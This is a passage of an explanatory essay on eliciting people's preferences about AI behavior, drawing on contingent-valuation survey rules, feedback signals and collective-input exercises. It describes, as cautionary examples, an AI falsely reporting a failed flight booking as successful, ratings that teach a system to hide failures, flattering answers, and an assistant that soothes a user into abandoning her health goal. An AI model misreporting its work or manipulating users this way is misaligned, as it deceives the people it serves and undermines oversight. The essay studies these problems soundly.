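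If the system were held to Bob's original preferences and he already believed in conspiracy theories, it would keep showing them to him forever, even if he might otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of a man who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that followed his original preferences would keep encouraging those patterns. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found that each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

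We can't tell from the mathematics alone which Bob is right. The numbers could be the same in a story about a man who learns to love opera, and most people would approve of that change. As with Joe's morning and midnight choices about his chatbot, someone has to judge which version of the person to trust.

### A click, a thumbs-up and a later judgment

Approval data also catches real faults. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped the company recognize its mistake with GPT-4o within two days of the full release. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' datasets, many of the agreeable answers that people preferred were agreeable because the user was right. A developer who ignored users' reactions would miss broken code, needless refusals and answers to the wrong question.

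The reply is convincing for faults that users can see, but weaker for the failed booking. Users gave a thumbs-down when the system honestly reported an error and a thumbs-up when it falsely reported success. The thumbs-down did signal a problem, and a developer who read a complaint and investigated could find and repair the booking tool. But training directly on the ratings penalizes the honest report, which teaches the system to hide the failure.

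How much a developer should trust users' reactions also depends on which reaction it records. Discussions of "user feedback" often don't distinguish between three signals that a person gives at different times and with different knowledge.

| Signal | When it comes | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A click or continued use | While the person is using the system | Answers that nobody reads or needs | Use out of habit, temptation or pressure |
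| A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Just after an answer | Faults the person can see | Hidden errors, flattery and later harm |
| A judgment made later, on reflection | After the person has acted on the answer | Advice that turned out badly | Changes that the system caused in the person |

Suppose an AI system falsely tells a traveler that it has booked her flight. She keeps chatting about hotels, which counts as use, and gives the answer a thumbs-up. A week later, at the airport, she learns that she has no ticket. The developer could find out whether the answer helped her only by asking her after that.

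The Twitter users answered right after reading each tweet, so their answers measure immediate approval, as thumbs-ups do, even though Milli and colleagues call them stated preferences. The ratings of flattering advice also measure immediate approval, because people gave them before they had apologized or refused to, and before they knew how the other person would respond. The studies therefore show that immediate approval can differ from engagement and from good advice, but they don't show what the same people would have said a month later.

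Return visits are a signal partway between use and later judgment. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of tempting content, they were a better guide to what users valued than session length, because users could predict whether a visit would be worth their time. That argument is weaker for flattery, because someone who thinks a flattering answer was objective has no reason to stay away. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to a flattering AI.

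Waiting for a later judgment helps most when the person has learned something from outside the system in the meantime. The traveler learned it at the airport, and a programmer learns it when the code fails. But someone whose chatbot has told her for a month that her sister was to blame may have learned nothing new, and her later rating could be as favorable as her first.

This is also a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman named Alice who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developer trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves that better than pressing her to eat well. In the end she eats badly, feels no guilt and is truly satisfied with the assistant. If surveyed then, she would give it full marks,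 though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

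## How should people be asked what AI behavior they want?

A developer could avoid this problem by asking people what they want before the system can influence them. Alice's first request was one such answer, and public surveys about AI behavior collect many more. How much to trust these answers depends on how the researcher asks, and economists have been writing rules for asking such questions since the 1980s.

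### The rules for a good survey

Besides personal interviews and a yes-or-no vote, Arrow and colleagues asked researchers to draw respondents at random from the population, to test the questionnaire and its photographs in advance, and to prefer the design that gives the lower value whenever the right choice is unclear. Respondents should have the option not to vote. Those who do vote should say why, and further questions should check whether they understood and believed what the interviewer told them. In a lawsuit, both sides should, if possible, approve the survey's main features before it begins.

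The panel would call a survey's findings unreliable if it had any one of five faults:

- Too many people refused to take part or to answer the question about value.
- The answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage.
- Respondents did not understand the task.
- Respondents did not believe that the environment would fully recover.
- Nobody asked respondents to explain their votes, or their explanations did not mention what the program would cost or was worth.

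The last fault matters because someone might vote yes to punish oil companies, which doesn't show what a clean coast is worth to her. The panel wanted a no-answer option because people will give an opinion if pressed. It cited national surveys in which close to a quarter of people chose "don't know" on most attitude questions when the interviewer offered it, but gave an opinion when the interviewer didn't.

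*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) replaced these rules with 23 recommendations. Its twelve authors include Hanemann and Vossler, so the guidance comes largely from people who use the method. They still favor a vote at a stated cost, careful testing, and follow-up questions, and they put more weight than the panel did on making respondents believe their answers count. They relaxed the rule on personal interviews, which few researchers had ever adopted, and a review of 17 comparisons found only minor differences between values from internet surveys and from other formats. Willingness to pay is no longer the automatic choice over willingness to accept, and a referendum is appropriate only where people would find one plausible.

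They also think a survey can sometimes do without a no-answer option. In several studies, people who would have chosen it voted no when it was missing, so the results were much the same. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI ratings, because a respondent who is unsure about a new program can vote to leave things as they are, while a rater who can't tell which of two responses is better still has to pick one.

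The largest change is that the panel would reject a survey for one serious fault, while Johnston and colleagues say that no single test should decide and that readers should weigh all the evidence. They regard adding-up tests as informative where they are feasible, but note that people's market choices routinely fail them too. Weighing all the evidence is a sensible way to judge a whole method. It is riskier when a developer surveys the public about its own product, because someone who can weigh everything afterwards can usually find a reason to discount a bad result. Some economists therefore advise researchers to publish their analysis plan before they see the data.

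The table translates the main checks for the two ways developers ask people about AI.

| Check | Survey about a rule for AI | Task of rating two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cost or trade-off | State what the rule would cost, such as harmless questions refused | State what the better response costs, such as a longer wait |
| No-answer option | Offer "I can't decide" beside yes and no | Offer "I can't tell" |
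| Reason for each answer | Ask why the person voted that way | Ask what made one response better |
| Understanding and belief | Ask what the rule would do and whether the developer would keep to it | Ask what the rater takes "helpful" to mean |
| Scope test | Tell separate groups that different numbers of people are affected | Show separate groups errors of different severity |
| Neutral starting point | Describe what the system does now without praise or alarm | Hide which company made each response |

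Developers should not rely heavily on the reasons people give, since participants in the choice-blindness experiment fluently justified choices they had not made. The reasons are useful mainly for seeing whether people mention the cost and the number affected. Neutral wording is also hard to achieve. Arrow and colleagues point out that fewer people agree to "forbid" something than to "not allow" it, although the two mean the same thing. Support for a principle might therefore depend on whether it begins "The AI must never" or "The AI should not".

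### One rule in four versions

Suppose a developer is considering a rule that its chatbot must check every medicine dose against an official list and refuse to answer if it cannot. The rule would prevent some serious poisonings but also make the chatbot refuse some harmless questions.

A researcher recruits 6,000 adults at random and assigns each to one of four versions. In three versions, the rule is the same but would prevent 10, 1,000 or 100,000 poisonings a year. In the fourth, the rule also requires the chatbot to check for dangerous combinations of medicines. It would prevent the same 1,000 poisonings from wrong doses and another 1,000 from combinations. The number of chatbot users is the same in every version. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researcher explains that the true number of poisonings is uncertain and that she is asking different people about different estimates.

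Each person reads that the rule would make the chatbot refuse a certain number of every 100 harmless questions about medicine, either 1, 5, 20 or 50. They vote yes or no on the rule, or say they can't decide, and explain their answer. They are then asked how many poisonings the rule would prevent, whether they believed that figure, and whether they think the developer will take any notice of the survey. The table shows invented results that would pass.

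| Poisonings prevented | People | Yes at 1 refusal | At 5 | At 20 | At 50 | Average refusals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 30% | 15% | 6% | 2% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 8% | 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 85% | 70% | 45% | 20% | 16.4 |
| 2,000, under the broader rule | 2,000 | 66% | 47% | 25% | 11% | 9.6 |

The last column is a cautious average, which treats someone who would accept 20 refusals but not 50 as accepting exactly 20. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies each share of yes votes by the step up from the previous cost. For 1,000 poisonings,

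0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.20 × 15 + 0.08 × 30 = 7.6

The group sizes depend on the differences she needs to detect. Arrow and colleagues note that a sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate a single yes-or-no share to within about 3 percentage points. For the difference between two groups of 1,000, the margin rises to about 4.4 points. Groups of that size are easily large enough to compare 10 poisonings with 100,000, where average support in the table differs by about 42 points. The broader rule beats the narrow one by only 5 points, so those two groups have 2,000 people each, which reduces the margin to about 3 points.

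Before collecting any answers, the researcher publishes the results that would count as failure:

- Support does not clearly fall as the number of refusals rises.
- The average for 100,000 poisonings is less than three times the average for 10.
- The broader rule gets clearly less support than the narrow rule that prevents 1,000 poisonings.
- More than a quarter of any group cannot say how many poisonings the rule would prevent.

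The threefold minimum is a judgment. A scope elasticity of 0.20, the floor in the critics' book on contingent valuation, would require a sixfold rise over this range. A lower minimum seems fair here because nobody can accept more than 100 refusals in 100, while a dollar amount has no ceiling. Another researcher might choose a different minimum, but would have to do so before seeing the votes.

Equal support for the broad and narrow rules could mean that people don't care about dangerous combinations, or that they pictured the same poisoned patient in both cases. To help settle this, the researcher could tell a fifth group that the narrow rule is already in force, with its refusals, and ask them to vote on adding the check for combinations. Based on the figures in the table, they should accept about 2 more refusals in every 100, the difference between 9.6 and 7.6. If they accepted 7 more,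 at least one of the averages would be wrong.

### Why not show everyone every version?

Showing each person all three numbers of poisonings would be cheaper. Arrow and colleagues rejected this approach for oil spills because they feared that "embedding will be forcibly avoided, still without realism." Someone who votes on a rule that prevents 10 poisonings and then on one that prevents 1,000 can see that the researcher is interested in the number. She will probably support the second rule more, but this shows only that she can put numbers in order.

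Johnston and colleagues are more open to asking one person several questions, since people may understand an unfamiliar choice better after some practice. They advise researchers to randomize the order of the questions and say it can be worth reporting results from first answers alone. A developer with a small budget could ask each person several questions, using the first answers for the scope test and the later ones for other purposes.

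Some AI researchers deliberately make people's answers more consistent. Every training method assumes a formula for how people choose, and in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit that formula rather than changing the formula.

In one study, participants compared short routes of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose one vehicle moves three squares away from the destination and picks up a coin, while another moves three squares toward it. The first scores −2 and the second −3, so a person who adds up the points prefers the first route. But the first vehicle ends up six moves farther from the destination, so a person who judges the drivers' decisions prefers the second. The usual training formula assumes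 that people add up the points, while another assumes that they judge by *regret*, which is how far a route falls short of the best possible decisions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people toward one formula or the other by displaying the relevant score beside each route, teaching people to calculate it, or rewording the question. The first two methods each made choices fit the intended formula significantly better, while rewording worked only in some cases. However, a better fit did not always produce a better system. Systems trained on the choices of people taught to judge by regret more often drove almost perfectly, while those trained on the choices of people taught to add up points did comparatively poorly.

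The training also transferred poorly when people judged routes in a new game about a spaceship. Those who had learned on the delivery grid to add up points still did so, but training in regret had no detectable effect. The people trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect they were tired. The untrained group also judged largely by regret already, which left less room for improvement.

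This kind of training is reasonable when the developer already knows what a good answer is and wants raters to apply that rule, but a developer should not train people when asking them what the rule should be. The researchers had taught everyone how the game awards points, so they could check whether the trained system played well. Nobody can check a survey about public values this way. If the researcher in the poisoning survey taught people to increase their support in proportion to the number of victims, they would pass her scope test, but she would have learned only that they can follow instructions.

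### Comparing one harm with another

The panel did not want each person to see several sizes of the same spill, but it thought comparisons between different spills could be useful. Arrow and colleagues reported that market researchers are better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand. People can often say which of two new products they would pay more for, even if the sums they name are unreliable. The panel suggested that the government commission careful valuations of a few standard oil spills, from small to large. A later survey could then ask whether people would pay more to prevent a new spill than to prevent Standard Spill A, or whether they would pay an amount between those for B and C. Kahneman and his coauthors later made a similar proposal.

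An AI developer could also ask people to compare new harms with a few standard cases. These might be a wrong bus time that makes someone late, a false statement that costs someone a job, and a wrong dose that puts someone in hospital. People would then say where a new harm falls among them, for example whether a leaked diary is closer to the lost job or to the hospital stay. The developer would learn how serious people think each harm is, which ordinary ratings leave out.

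The developer would still need to decide how much worse the hospital stay is than the late arrival. That number cannot be derived from the comparisons, and any error in it would carry over to all the other harms. The choice of standard cases also matters, because a leaked diary would seem trivial next to a list made up entirely of medical disasters.

### What developers have tried

In the 2023 exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the votes were used to train a model. Participants could vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure", and normally had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing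 principles. They removed duplicates and statements they thought irrelevant or offensive, which left 275. They then took the most widely supported statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own document. Finally, they trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and did about as well in language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its principles, so they could not tell participants whether a particular rule they voted for had taken effect.

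By the standards of contingent valuation, the exercise had strengths. Participants could choose not to answer, and they knew their votes would help train a chatbot. The researchers also merged overlapping statements by hand, so that an idea would not gain weight just because many people had proposed it. But participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a principle, and they did not have to choose between conflicting principles. The researchers did not ask for reasons during the vote, and they did not test versions of the same statement that affected different numbers of people.

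In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about examples instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed some, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical.

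The 80 percent agreement rate is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of responses, guessing would give 50 percent. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on earlier human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the written rules.

Unlike the vote on principles, this exercise collected people's reasons, and concrete responses are easier to understand than abstract rules. But OpenAI chose the requests and nearly all the responses, and it lists several checks it did not make. Participants judged each case in isolation, so someone could favor allowing erotica without considering how to protect children. The researchers inferred general rules from people's rankings and never asked participants whether they supported the rules. Asking would have taken little effort, and failing to ask is the most serious omission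 because the same ranking can support many different rules. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested the effect of having to choose between priorities. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), they first ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents representing simulated people were to write an AI policy in ordinary language. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. When the researchers then gave the agents a fixed budget to divide among four priorities, they disagreed. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Simulated people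 may be more agreeable than real ones, but the result suggests that easy agreement on general principles is weak evidence of what people would give up for them.

Next, 746 real people each tried three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents, having an agent speak for them in such a discussion, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. On average, having an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and speaking in person, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. These figures measure how people felt about the process, not whether the budgets matched what they wanted. People also changed their views, most of all when they took part directly. They may have learned something, or they may have formed their preferences in conversation with the agents.

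The budget requires a trade-off, which the other two exercises did not. But a heading such as "limits on government surveillance" does not show how many people would benefit or by how much. The study produced budgets but did not change any model.

### Whose answers count?

Survey designers have to decide whom to ask before they can add up the answers. Arrow and colleagues described a survey about the Nestucca oil spill that covered only households in Washington State and British Columbia. The researchers may have thought that people elsewhere cared little, or they may have chosen those places because agencies of the two governments were paying. Johnston and colleagues note that formal studies of national policy typically ignore residents of other countries, even when the policy affects them.

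AI companies have customers around the world but survey whoever is easy to reach. OpenAI required participants to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the participants in PRISM as English-speaking crowdworkers, and the typical person finished a survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with friends or family, because they had given poor data in a trial run. This probably improved the answers, but someone who has never heard of generative AI can still lose a job or be refused a loan because of it.

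A researcher who has chosen the people must then decide how to combine their votes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that the 2023 exercise involves a kind of majority rule. That is true, but Huang and colleagues did try to protect minorities. Using people's voting patterns, they sorted participants into two groups, A with 708 people and B with 386. They then scored each statement by multiplying the two rates of agreement:

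score = share of A who agree × share of B who agree

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. Suppose 86 percent of group A and 86 percent of group B agree with one statement, while 95 percent of A and 70 percent of B agree with another. Overall support is about 86 percent for both statements, but the first scores 0.74 and is included, while the second scores 0.67 and is excluded. The method therefore makes it harder for the larger group to outvote the smaller one.

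This scoring method does not protect a minority too small to form its own group. If 50 members of B opposed a rule that the rest of B and 95 percent of A supported, the score would be 0.83 and the rule would be included. Those 50 people might be the only ones the rule affects. Huang and colleagues also could not ensure that their sample was representative by race, because the survey company did not track race.

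The form of the question also gives some people more influence than others. When a survey measures value in dollars, a rich person who cares a little can outweigh a poor person who cares a lot. This is a reason to ask instead how many refusals or how much waiting people would accept, since these burdens are more nearly equal for everyone. AI representatives introduce another inequality. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that people had more influence on the final budget if they told their agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents based on Claude had the most influence, and those based on Mistral had the least. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, could get more of what they want without having a stronger preference or a better argument.

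### Combining what people say with what they do

Surveys and behavior can correct each other where they cover the same choices. Logs record real decisions, but only about options that already exist, while researchers can use surveys to ask people about options that nobody has built. Johnston and colleagues cite 1994 work by Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams that combined the two kinds of data on environmental amenities, and warn against assuming that behavior always gives the true value.

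One way to combine the data is to assume that people want the same things in both settings but answer surveys less carefully. Let g be how much more a typical user values one option than another. Then

share who choose it in practice = σ(g)

share who say they would choose it = σ(λ × g)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and λ is below 1 if survey answers are noisier than real choices. Suppose a chatbot has a fast mode and a slower, more careful one. In practice 73 percent of users choose the careful mode, so g is 1. In a survey only 62 percent say they would, so λ × g is 0.5 and λ is 0.5. The developer also asks about a planned mode that checks its sources, and 68 percent say they would choose it over the fast mode. That corresponds to 0.75 in the survey and therefore to 1.5 in practice, so the developer can expect about 82 percent of users to choose it.

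The prediction fails if people answer surveys differently for reasons other than noise, such as wanting to seem responsible. The developer can't detect this from a single choice that appears in both the logs and the survey, but with ten such choices it can check whether the same λ fits them all. If λ varies widely, the two sources differ by more than noise, and the developer has no good basis for predicting how people will use the new mode.

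Questions can also help explain behavior. If Joe says he wants shorter conversations with his chatbot and then sets a timer, his statement and his action support each other. If he ignores the timer, the developer learns that his statement, his behavior, or both are a poor guide to what he wants.

None of this works for wishes about other people's conversations, because the logs don't record those wishes. For these, Arrow and colleagues suggested the best available check, comparing surveys with real referendums, as researchers later did in Corvallis. A university could let its students vote on binding rules for its chatbot, and a researcher could survey a separate sample beforehand. If the survey predicted several such votes well, it would deserve more trust on questions nobody will vote on. The evidence would be strongest for questions similar to those the students voted on, and weaker for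 rules that affect people far from campus.
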